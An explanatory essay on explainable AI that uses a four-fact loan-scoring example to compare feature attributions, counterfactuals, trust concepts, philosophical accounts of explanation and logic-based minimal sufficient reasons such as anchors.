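# When an AI system's explanation is enough to understand, trust or act on its output

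## What counts as an explanation, and enough for what?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a substantial explanation component. Interest revived as machine learning produced models, especially deep neural networks, whose workings nobody can follow by reading them. Such systems now contribute to medical diagnoses, loan decisions and jail sentence recommendations, and both American and European law call for some account of the reasons.

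The field has no general standard for when an explanation is good enough. Martens and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because the answer depends on who receives the explanation, what they want it for, and the circumstances. An explanation can be enough to understand a system, to trust it to the right degree, or to act well on its output, and it can be enough for one of these but not the others.

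An explanation, in the broad sense, is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it produces outputs in general. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) count any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process as an explanation. They deliberately don't require an explanation to be correct, informative or intelligible, and treat those as separate tests. This is sensible because a bad explanation is still an explanation, and one can then ask what is wrong with it.

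### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores each applicant on four facts and approves the loan at 7 points or more. One applicant has a low income and has missed payments, but has a steady job and owns a home.

| Fact | Points available | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 3 | 0 |
| No missed payments | 3 | 0 |
| More than two years in the same job | 2 | 2 |
| Owns a home | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3 |

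The score is 3, and the lender refuses the loan. A reader can check every claim about this model by addition, though real credit models have many more inputs and harder arithmetic. Four yes-or-no facts give sixteen possible kinds of applicant. The model approves only the three that have a high income, a clean payment record, and either the job, the home or both.

One way the lender could explain the refusal is with a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down. Compared with an applicant who has full marks, the low income and the missed payments each lowered the score by 3 points, while the job and the home had no effect. Compared with an applicant who has no points at all, the job added 2 points and the home added 1, while the income and the missed payments had no effect. Both attributions are correct, because the numbers depend on the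 comparison. The same is true of SHAP, a common attribution method that uses mathematics from game theory and measures each input against a default value.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. With a high income and no missed payments, this applicant would have scored 9 and received the loan. Either change alone would have raised the score only to 6, so the explanation has to mention both. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions. It appeals to companies partly because it need not disclose the model's inner workings.

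The lender could also point to similar past cases in which it refused applicants with low incomes and missed payments. Or it could state the rule that nobody with a low income gets a loan. That rule is true of this model because the other three facts add up to 6 at most. Low income is therefore a sufficient reason for refusal, meaning it fixes the outcome whatever the other facts are.

A written rationale gives the reasons for a decision in ordinary prose. The lender might write that the applicant's income and payment history did not support the loan despite stable employment. A loan officer or a language model could write that sentence without consulting the points.

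If the lender gave the whole file to a language model, the model might also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text produced before or along with its answer. The trace might show no points for income or payments, 2 for the job and 1 for the home, followed by a refusal because the total of 3 is below 7. Although this text looks like the calculation itself, its appearance doesn't establish that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer.

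Finally, the system might cite a source, such as the credit record that lists the missed payments. The applicant can then check a fact behind the refusal, and perhaps find that the record is wrong, but can't tell from the citation how much that fact counted. On a narrow view, a citation is therefore evidence rather than an explanation, though the NIST definition is broad enough to include it.

### Single decisions and whole models

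Most of these explanations are local, meaning they concern one decision or a small group of similar ones. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs. The lender's points table with its threshold is global, and the statement about the 9 points this applicant might have had is local. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, makes the same distinction using a plant-identification app. A general explanation would be that the app uses colour and leaf shape, while an explanation of one output would be that this leaf is not a maple because it lacks five points.

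A global explanation often yields local ones, since anyone with the table can work out a particular score. It is harder to get a global explanation from a local one, because someone who knows only why the lender refused this applicant knows little about the other fifteen.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are readable by design, such as the points table or a small decision tree, which reaches its output through a short series of yes-or-no questions. These models serve as their own explanations. For a large neural network, developers usually add an explanation afterwards with separate software. LIME, a well-known example, explains one decision at a time. It feeds the model many slightly altered versions of the input and fits a simpler model to the outputs. Its explanation comes from that simpler model.

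Martens and colleagues see some irony in this, because the remedy for one complicated system is a second one. The second can also miss what the first is doing. For example, a crude method might change one fact at a time about the refused applicant and record only whether the lender said yes or no. Raising the income or clearing the payment record gives 6 points, and losing the job or the home lowers the score further. The lender says no every time, so the method would wrongly suggest that none of the four facts matters.

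Phillips and colleagues report that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes a common argument against using readable models everywhere, which is that they are less accurate. She argues that in many cases a readable model loses no accuracy. But a readable model does not by itself explain its decisions to a person. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the social science on explanation, distinguishes making decisions that a person could understand from explaining them to a person. He describes explanation as a transfer of knowledge from an explainer to someone else, which depends on what the explainer thinks that person already believes. A person who has never seen a credit score may need more than the table.

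### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People often defend explanations by saying they create trust, but "trust" has several meanings. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. It also reports a rival definition, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. The definitions differ on whether trust is an attitude or an intention, but both describe a willingness to depend on something under uncertainty, which is what matters most for explanations. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire.

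Reliance is a behaviour, so a loan officer who follows a model's output is relying on it, whatever they feel about it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Other factors can intervene along the way, including workload, lack of time and the operator's confidence in their own judgement. An officer with forty files to finish by evening may follow a score they distrust. Another may trust the score but still work out each case by hand because nobody has shown them how to open the software. Inferring reliance from a questionnaire about trust would give the wrong answer for both officers.

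Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the person. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", a stated behaviour that someone expects of the model. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The lender's model might perfectly keep the contract "treat applicants with the same four facts alike" but do badly on "separate those who will repay from those who will not". A claim that the model is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it names the contract.

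On their account, trust also requires risk, and the loan officer and the applicant face different risks. The officer risks a borrower defaulting, while the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. So one may have good grounds for trust when the other has none, even with the same model and the same score.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also say that trust has poor resolution when large changes in a system's capability barely affect it, and high specificity when a person attaches it to particular functions. For example, an officer might trust the score for salaried applicants but doubt it for the self-employed.

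Jacovi and colleagues propose a stricter, causal test. They argue that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would lower the trust. Suppose an officer trusts a good model because the software looks expensive. The level of trust may be right, but only by luck, and it would not fall if the model deteriorated. The causal test seems better because it shows that an explanation has to give the person something that would have looked different if the system had been worse.

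Warranted trust can come from an explanation or from a track record. People trust a doctor who cites respectable studies, and they also trust one with a long record of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues call these intrinsic and extrinsic trust. Explanation supports intrinsic trust, which requires that the person grasp how the model really reasons and that this reasoning match what the person already thinks good reasoning looks like. Someone with no view about how to judge credit can therefore read the whole points table and still have no reason to trust it.

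### Three aims and three audiences

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, define understanding, the first aim, as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject. They argue that how much understanding is adequate depends on the person, the subject and the purpose. Truth does not depend on any of these, so an explanation can satisfy its reader completely and still be false.

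Understanding a model differs from understanding the thing it models. Martens and colleagues give the example of one applicant who asks why the system denied them credit and another who asks why they are not creditworthy. The points table explains the denial but not the lack of creditworthiness, because a model can predict default well from facts that are only correlated with its causes.

An explanation should lead people to trust a system the right amount, which may be less than they did before. Martens and colleagues list increasing acceptance and adoption as one purpose of AI explanations, but a lender could achieve that with a reassuring account of a bad model. That account would fail by the standard of calibration, because a successful explanation would lead people to distrust the model.

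Acting well means different things to different people. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), decision-makers who use a system want appropriate trust in it, while people whose lives it affects want to contest the decision or find recourse, meaning steps that would get them a different one. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists more groups, including developers, deployers and regulators. Those groups generally have, or can demand, more access to the system than the people in the hardest position: the professional who uses the output, the person it concerns, and the public.

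The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the score in this case. The applicant has to decide whether to dispute the refusal, change something and reapply, or give up. Members of the public, who may never apply to this lender, have to decide whether to accept a society in which lenders use such models. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, doubt that "decide" is the right word, since most people are subject to AI without having chosen it and often without knowing about it.

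For the public, the relevant attitude is social trust, the trust of people who cannot inspect a system and depend on those who run it. The idea comes from research on hazards such as chemicals and power stations. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), as quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, describe it as willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing a technology or another matter of public health and safety. *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* (Tang, Wei and Ren, 2026) divides it into belief in the managers' competence and belief in their integrity. A person can hold one belief without the other, for example by thinking the lender's statisticians are excellent but suspecting the lender of using them to exploit the poor. Knowles and Richards place the public's trust further from the machine, in the rules that bind organisations like the lender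 and the bodies that enforce those rules.

### Where one explanation serves one aim and fails another

Take the attribution that charges 3 points to low income and 3 to missed payments. It is correct, and it helps the applicant understand the score. But the applicant could easily read it as two separate remedies, win a large pay rise in the same job, reapply with 6 points, and receive a second refusal. The counterfactual would have prevented this, because it names both changes together. (It is still imperfect as advice, since nobody can go back and make a missed payment.)

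The counterfactual has the opposite weakness. A University of Sydney summary of Wachter and colleagues' proposal describes it as a way to help people act rather than merely understand, and the loan example fits that description. An applicant given only the counterfactual does not know that the job counts for twice as much as the home, or that someone with a high income and a clean record but neither job nor home would also miss the threshold, scoring 6 points.

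More detail does not by itself make an explanation sufficient. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval. A developer looking for faults in the system might want that list.

The complete points table shows the officer exactly how the model scores people, but it doesn't answer the main question, which is whether people who score below 7 tend to default. Past repayment records would provide evidence of that, but they wouldn't help an applicant who wanted to know what to change. For this particular file, a list of the model's inputs may help the officer most. Google PAIR points out that people who know what data a system uses can notice when they have critical information that the system lacks. If the officer knows that the missed payments were a bank's clerical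 error, the list shows that the model can't take this into account, which gives the officer a reason to override it.

Jacovi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model is right only half the time but its mistakes follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern lets the user tell when to follow the model, even though it doesn't make the model more accurate. The user couldn't tell this from the 50% accuracy figure alone.

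The public learns very little from these explanations. A neighbour who reads the applicant's refusal letter, with its correct attribution and counterfactual, learns how the model treated one person. The letter contains no evidence about whether the lender applies the same table to everyone, whether anybody checks the table against actual defaults, or what happens to the lender if it cheats.

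## What do philosophy and psychology say makes an explanation good?

Philosophers have mostly asked what it takes for one fact to explain another, while psychologists have asked which explanations people give and accept. AI researchers made little use of either literature when they began building explanation methods. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 social science publications, complains that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation looks like. He thinks this is risky because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a lay user needs.

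### Why this rather than that

Miller's review found that explanations are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and he calls the alternative they have in mind the "foil". In his example, a system sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Someone who asks why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" needs to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Pointing out that it has no stinger wouldn't help, because beetles don't have one either.

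The foil matters just as much for the refused loan. If the applicant asks why the lender refused rather than approved, the answer is the low income and the missed payments together. If the applicant had a clean record and a score of 6 last year, and asks why the score has fallen to 3, the answer is the missed payments alone, because the income was low both times. If the applicant asks why the lender didn't offer a smaller loan, none of the four facts is an answer, because the model can only approve or refuse.

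AI researchers often use "contrastive" to mean "counterfactual". Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, objects that "why this rather than that?" calls for facts, while "what would have brought about that instead?" calls for a hypothetical. The answers can differ, as they do for another applicant who has a high income but has missed payments, has no steady job and rents. Those last three facts count against this person, who scores 3. A clean payment record and owning a home would raise the score to 7, which is enough for approval. That counterfactual leaves out the job, although not having a steady one lowered the score by 2 points.

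### Picking out a few causes

People don't expect an explanation to give the whole causal history of an event. Miller remarks that the causes of a physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. People explain an event by selecting one or two of its causes. This selection is biased, and the influences Miller reviews include how abnormal a cause is, whether someone could have controlled it, and whether it broke a social norm.

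Missed payments fit those descriptions better than a low income, so a person explaining the refusal might well mention only the payments. That would be a poor choice in this model, because each fact takes off 3 points and either one is enough for a refusal. So evidence about how people select causes doesn't show that their choices are good.

Miller also reports that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them. If the lender told the applicant only that it refuses most people with similar files, the applicant would still ask why it refuses them.

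### The question and its context

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made context part of the definition of explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has three parts: the fact to explain, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for what kind of reason is relevant. The wording may express only the fact, with context supplying the other two. When an applicant asks "Why did the lender refuse this loan?", the relevant reasons may be things in the file that the applicant could correct or change. A loan officer asking the same question may want to know which facts predict default, and a regulator may want to know whether the grounds were lawful.

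Philosophers call theories of this kind pragmatic. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) describes a non-pragmatic theory as one in which an explanation is the correct answer to a question, whoever hears it, while a pragmatic theory treats an explanation as a good answer to give a particular audience. A printout of every number in a neural network might meet the non-pragmatic standard and still be useless to a loan applicant.

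Context can settle which question someone is asking without settling whether an answer is true. The applicant may decide that only changeable facts are of interest, but can't decide how many points they lost for missed payments. This answers the objection that if context decides what counts as an explanation, anything might count as one. For example, an applicant who believes in astrology might accept their star sign as the reason for the refusal. Páez thinks van Fraassen's theory lacks any objectivity for this sort of reason.

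### How much to say

Miller describes explanation as part of a conversation, and the best-known rules for conversation come from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice argued that people who talk to each other assume that the other person is cooperating, and he spelled this out in four maxims:

- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
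- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

These maxims matter for explanations because listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Suppose the lender writes, "We refused your loan because of missed payments." The missed payments were enough for a refusal. But an applicant who assumes the lender has said all that is needed will infer that a clean record would have brought approval, when the score would have been only 6. Saying too much can also mislead. If the letter lists all four facts, the applicant may suppose that their job and home counted against them, since the lender would otherwise have had no reason to mention either.

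In conversation, a listener who needs more can ask for it. Miller's imaginary user asks why the system chose "spider", then how it counted the legs, then how it knows that spiders have eight. A lender writing a letter has to guess the follow-up questions. Grice's maxims also describe people who want the conversation to succeed, and a lender that mainly wants to avoid complaints may not want that.

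### What people find satisfying

Philosophers and psychologists call the features that make one explanation better than another, such as simplicity and breadth, "explanatory virtues". The psychologist Tania Lombrozo tested simplicity with invented alien diseases. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that her participants generally favoured explanations with fewer causes, but chose the more probable explanation when they had information about probability, even if it was more complex. This suggests that people use simplicity partly as a stand-in for probabilities they don't know. The paper also describes work by Johnson and colleagues, who say that complexity has its own appeal because an explanation with more causes has more ways to fit the evidence.

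How satisfying people find an explanation also depends on the event it explains. Lim and Oppenheimer gave people descriptions of events with either one relevant detail or three. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation in both cases, but it rose faster for the complex events. They hypothesize that people expect an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains, which they call complexity matching. A loan applicant might therefore accept a one-sentence reason from a lender that uses a four-line points table, but distrust an equally true sentence from a lender that uses a model with hundreds of inputs.

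Blom and colleagues ran a study with 123 online participants and five industry experts, using an automated reasoning system that drew conclusions about ships and weather. People tended to prefer more detailed explanations, except for the most detailed ones, which included low-level logical steps. The experts did not need background knowledge that other readers might want.

All these studies measured what people like. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) points to a difficulty in applying such work to AI, since accounts of explanatory virtue usually compare explanations already assumed to be true. An explanation of an AI system often only approximates the model, and simplicity can then make a wrong explanation more attractive.

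### Noticing that something is missing

The psychologist Frank Keil observes that the world is too complex for individuals to hold highly detailed explanations of it, so they rely on partial ones and often overestimate how well they understand it, a bias known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Although any explanation could go further, people judge some more complete than others. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani propose that an explanation seems complete when a person can picture it as a single sequence of events, and incomplete when it takes two or more separate pictures.

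They tested this by asking people to play a teacher marking students' explanations from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). Some explanations formed a causal chain. For example, releasing a valve causes an invented machine to engage a pump, which causes it to narrow an aperture. Others gave two separate causes of one effect, or two effects of one cause.

| Form of explanation | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (50 people) |
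|---|---|---|
| Chain with two steps | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Two causes, one effect | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| One cause, two effects | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Chain with one step | 2.71 | not included |

The low rating for one-step chains went against the theory, and the other differences are modest. If the pattern carries over from invented machines to loans, though, it creates a problem for an honest lender. The accurate explanation of the refusal has two causes and one effect. A chain in which the low income kept the score below 7 and the score led to the refusal would also be true, and would probably seem more complete, but it would omit the missed payments.

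People tend to rate explanations as better when they find them more complete. In an earlier study by Zemla and colleagues, perceived incompleteness and quality had a correlation of −0.65. But Korman and Khemlani argue that an explanation can have either completeness or quality without the other, because quality depends on evidence and completeness depends on identifying and connecting the relevant causes. For example, some astronomers posit an unseen ninth planet to explain a wobble in the solar system. This explanation is good because it accounts for many observations, but incomplete because nobody has established what the planet is made of or how it affects its neighbours. Conversely, a fabricated credit history could supply every step leading to a refusal without any evidence for them.

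### The explanation game

The explanation game is a formal framework meant to turn several of these ideas into measurable quantities. It has two imaginary players, Alice, who wants to know why an algorithm produced a particular output, and Bob, who helps her. She tells him which other output she had in mind, how detailed an account she wants, what choices she faces and how much she values each result. Bob fits a simpler model to the algorithm, and Alice uses it to answer what-if questions until she can answer them on her own.

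The explanation then gets three scores. Accuracy measures how closely Bob's model matches the original algorithm. Simplicity measures how well Alice can predict Bob's model, so it depends on her as well as on the length of a formula. Relevance is the expected value of the best action open to her once she has the explanation. In symbols, it is the maximum over her actions *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *C*) | *E*], where *u* is the value she places on a result, *C* is the possible cause and *E* is what she has learned.

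The argument for including relevance as a criterion uses the example of a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. The bank refuses a poor Black woman and tells her that the reason was her finances, which is accurate and simple. Citing her race would be just as accurate and simple, and would help her decide whether to sue. A bank can therefore give a true and brief explanation while choosing the cause that suits it.

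Once the players have found the best explanations available, they can improve one score only by making another worse. Alice may choose among these explanations according to her needs. But the framework also sets a minimum for each of the three scores, and none of the best explanations may meet all three minimums, in which case none is good enough.

The game is demanding because Alice has to be perfectly rational and put numbers on her preferences. But people often seek an explanation with some choice already in mind, and a rough ranking of results may be enough to start with. Existing tools take too little input from her. LIME and SHAP, as originally designed, explain why a score differs from the average and don't let the user choose another foil, so someone with an average credit score can't use them to find out why it isn't a good one.

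### Can a false account give real understanding?

Páez thinks the goal should be understanding rather than explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally held that everything in an explanation must be true. He thinks nobody can meet that condition when explaining a deep neural network's individual decisions, but that an account can be partly false and still provide understanding. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which makes the subway easier to understand, provided the lines, stations and intersections are right. An engineer can use Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

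His account is pragmatic because the right simplification depends on the user's knowledge, expertise and time. But he also requires that a simplified model fit the original well and that users be told where it fails. He thinks changing inputs and watching the outputs isn't enough, because a pattern that held in past data may fail in new data, and someone who doesn't know how the model works can't tell when that will happen.

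Critics doubt that simplified models of AI systems provide genuine understanding. Babic and colleagues say they produce "ersatz understanding", since the reasons they give may not be the ones behind the decision. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, are less critical. They call such models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, which trained professionals can use to predict what a system will do and how it might fail. But giving someone the model itself as an explanation seems to them harder than necessary.

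Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, answers Babic and colleagues by comparing LIME with the ideal gas law. The law gets the mechanism wrong by treating gas molecules as if they didn't interact, and its predictions are imperfect, but students still learn something about gases from it. Deliberate distortions of this kind, called idealisations, can make a model simple enough to grasp, show which factors don't matter, and isolate the pattern of interest. Fleisher argues that LIME does all three. He admits that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most, so he is defending the approach in principle, not every explanation people now receive.

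Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad, and asks what separates good distortions from bad ones. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that let deposits from roads spread only 5 km, while those from farms travelled much further. This saved computation but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. By contrast, the gas law, in the conditions where it applies, distorts only what makes no real difference to the result. Sullivan therefore proposes, as one test, that removing the features an explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the decision unchanged.

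The loan model shows how demanding such a test is. Suppose the lender explains it with the rule that only people with a high income and no missed payments get a loan, and that all of them do. This rule gives the right answer for fifteen of the sixteen kinds of applicant. It fails only for those with a high income and a clean record but neither the job nor the home, who score 6 and are refused. The rule implies that the job and the home make no difference. That is true for the twelve kinds of applicant who lack a high income or a clean record, because they can score at most 6. For the other four kinds, the job and the home determine the outcome. The false rule is therefore a harmless simplification for the refused applicant, but it misleads someone with a high income and a clean record.

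Sullivan judges that LIME and SHAP do not reliably pass tests of this sort. In one comparison she cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model, and other researchers have constructed cases in which both tools fail to show the most important feature. Counterfactual explanations face a similar problem, because someone has to choose which of many possible changes to mention. Unlike physicists, who generally know where the gas law breaks down, a loan applicant is also unlikely to know where LIME does.

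Some philosophers of science think even the gas law is a poor precedent. They hold that its true parts provide the understanding, while its false assumption about molecules only makes the calculation easier. On that view, a simplified explanation of an AI system is worth only as much as the truths it helps a person see. This seems right to me for the loan rule, which is useful to the refused applicant only because it is correct about people like them.

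Someone can understand the model without understanding why people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not close this gap. Tests of reliability compare predictions with outcomes, and tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model, so neither compares how the model works with how the world works. That comparison requires outside evidence, such as an experiment or an established theory. They accept that, alongside such evidence, the explanation can suggest hypotheses worth testing.

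### Where the criteria agree and conflict

On most of these accounts, a good explanation answers the question a particular person is asking, and listing every cause rarely does that. The accounts also differ less over truth than the dispute about idealisation suggests. Páez and Fleisher both allow an explanation to contain some false statements, but not to be wrong about what mattered to the decision.

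Being easy to follow conflicts most sharply with covering many cases. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) says an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but warns that the most accurate explanations are hard for people to interpret. It proposes judging a method by how it performs across the whole range from simple to complete. In the loan example, the two-fact answer suits an applicant who wants to know about this refusal, while an officer who handles all sixteen kinds of applicant needs the table.

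A satisfying explanation can also misdescribe the model. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma between faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories only weakly connected to what the model did. It adds that even a faithful explanation can give readers a false sense of understanding. The loan case suggests establishing which facts made the difference first, and only then using psychology to decide how to present them. A lender that started from what applicants find satisfying could end up presenting the tidy chain about low income, and the applicant would never learn that approval would also require a record without the missed payments.

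## When do a few reasons guarantee the output?

Working out which facts settled a decision is partly a problem in logic. A sufficient reason is one or more facts, such as the refused applicant's low income, that guarantee the output whatever the other facts are. It is minimal if dropping any one of its facts would remove the guarantee.

A minimal sufficient reason has several names. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls it a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) calls it an abductive explanation. Abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to what would account for it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the term "sufficient reason". In symbols, if *f* is the model and *x* is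 the applicant's file, a set *S* of facts from the file is a sufficient reason when *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible file *z* that agrees with *x* on *S*.

### Dropping facts one at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues use a simple procedure to find a minimal sufficient reason. They start with all the facts, which together guarantee the output. They then take each fact in turn and check whether the output could change if that fact, along with any already dropped, were free to vary. They drop the fact if the output couldn't change and keep it otherwise.

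For the refused applicant, who needs 7 points, the procedure goes like this:

| Fact tested | Highest possible score if it can vary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 6 | Drop |
| Missed payments | 9 | Keep |
| Steady job | 6 | Drop |
| Owns a home | 6 | Drop |

Only the missed payments remain, and they guarantee a refusal on their own. If the lender had tested the missed payments before the income, the procedure would have dropped them and kept the low income. So the refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons, the low income and the missed payments, and the order of testing determines which one the applicant hears about.

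A minimal reason is not always the shortest. Suppose another applicant has all four facts against them and scores 0. Going in the same order, the procedure drops the low income and then the missed payments, since someone with neither a steady job nor a home can score at most 6. It then has to keep the facts about the job and the home, even though the low income alone would have been a shorter reason.

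### What would keep the decision and what would change it

A sufficient reason identifies what would keep the output the same, while a refused applicant usually wants to know what would change it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved how the two are related in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. Call a set of facts a minimal change if altering them can change the output but altering only some of them can't. Every minimal sufficient reason shares at least one fact with every minimal change. Removing any fact from a minimal reason leaves a set that no longer overlaps every minimal change, and removing any fact from a minimal change leaves a set that no longer overlaps every minimal reason.

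A sufficient reason must share at least one fact with any change that flips the output. If they shared none, someone could make the change without altering any fact in the reason. The output would then change even though the reason guarantees that it stays the same, which is a contradiction.

Four applicants show the pattern:

| Applicant | Score | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
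| Low income, missed payments, job, home | 3, refused | Income alone; payments alone | Income and payments together |
| All four facts unfavourable | 0, refused | Income alone; payments alone; job and home together | Income, payments and job; income, payments and home |
| High income, clean record, job, no home | 8, approved | Income, payments and job together | Income alone; payments alone; job alone |
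| All four facts favourable | 9, approved | Income, payments and job; income, payments and home | Income alone; payments alone; job and home together |

A letter that cites only the missed payments gives the original applicant the shortest possible reason, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what to change. Overturning a decision requires changing at least one fact in every sufficient reason, so if several reasons have no facts in common, at least that many facts have to change. A one-fact reason can therefore make a decision look easy to reverse when other one-fact reasons make it hard.

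Darwiche and Hirth would allow the lender to write that the refusal would stand *even if* the income were high, *because* of the missed payments. They reserve a plain "because" for decisions with only one sufficient reason, so by their standard the lender could not write only "because you missed payments".

Giving only one reason can also hide something about the model. Darwiche and Hirth imagine a college that admits Susan, who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown. The exam and the grades are one sufficient reason for admitting her, and the exam and the hometown are another. Susan would have got in without the rich hometown, so a letter that mentioned only the exam and the grades would be true. But it would hide the second reason, which means that the college would admit some people with worse grades only because of where they live.

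According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a fact appears in some minimal sufficient reason if and only if it appears in some minimal change. The refused applicant's job and home appear in neither, so the lender can leave them out of both kinds of explanation.

For some models, the changes are also easier to compute than sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that an efficient algorithm can list every minimal change for a decision tree, but not every sufficient reason. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), Darwiche and Ji found a similar difference for a broader class of models. Their algorithm lists the shortest changes efficiently, but finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard. A lender that uses such a model can't easily blame computational difficulty for failing to tell applicants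 what would have changed the result.

### Trading certainty for brevity

It takes three facts to guarantee approval for the approved applicant with a high income, a clean record and a steady job but no home. Suppose the lender mentions only the income and the record. Those are worth 6 points, and the total could be 6, 7, 8 or 9 depending on whether the applicant has a steady job and a home. The model approves three of these four combinations. If all four are equally likely, approval is 75% likely given the two facts, and adding the job makes it certain.

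*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that strict sufficient reasons are often criticized for demanding too much. Researchers therefore also study probabilistic ones, which only have to fix the output with a probability of at least a threshold δ. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) writes the condition as P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ δ. The income and the record meet a threshold of 70% but not one of 95%.

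That verdict depends on the population of applicants. Suppose that among people with a high income and a clean record, 90% have a steady job and half own a home, regardless of whether they have a steady job. Then only 5% have neither, so the same two facts make approval 95% likely. Anyone who claims that a short reason is "almost always" enough needs to specify the population.

Adding a fact can also weaken a probabilistic reason. This applicant doesn't own a home, and adding that fact to the income and the record lowers the probability of approval from 75% to 50%, because approval then depends entirely on the job. Adding facts never weakens a strict guarantee, and the drop-one-fact procedure relies on that. With a threshold of 70%, a lender that tried dropping the job first would keep it, because the remaining facts give only 50%. It would then drop the fact about the home and finish with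 the income, the record and the job, although the income and the record alone would have met the threshold.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that a looser standard does not, in general, make short reasons easier to find. Deciding whether a sufficiently small set of reasons exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that computer scientists assume to be significantly harder than the better-known class NP. No efficient algorithm can come reasonably close to the smallest set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

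### Anchors

The best-known practical method relies on sampling, so it does not give a strict guarantee. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as an if-then rule that fits a given case and under which the model nearly always gives the same output. The paper sets the threshold at 95%. In one example, a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative labelled "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor was the words "not" and "bad". When the researchers replaced the other words with similar ones, the model almost always still labelled the sentence positive.

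The search starts with an empty rule and tries adding one condition at a time. For each candidate rule, it runs the model on altered inputs that satisfy the rule and estimates precision, which is how often the output stays the same. It keeps the ten best candidates and extends them again. Among the rules that reach the threshold, it selects the one with the largest coverage, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. But because it estimates precision from samples, it can guarantee only that the rule is very likely to be right at least 95% of the time.

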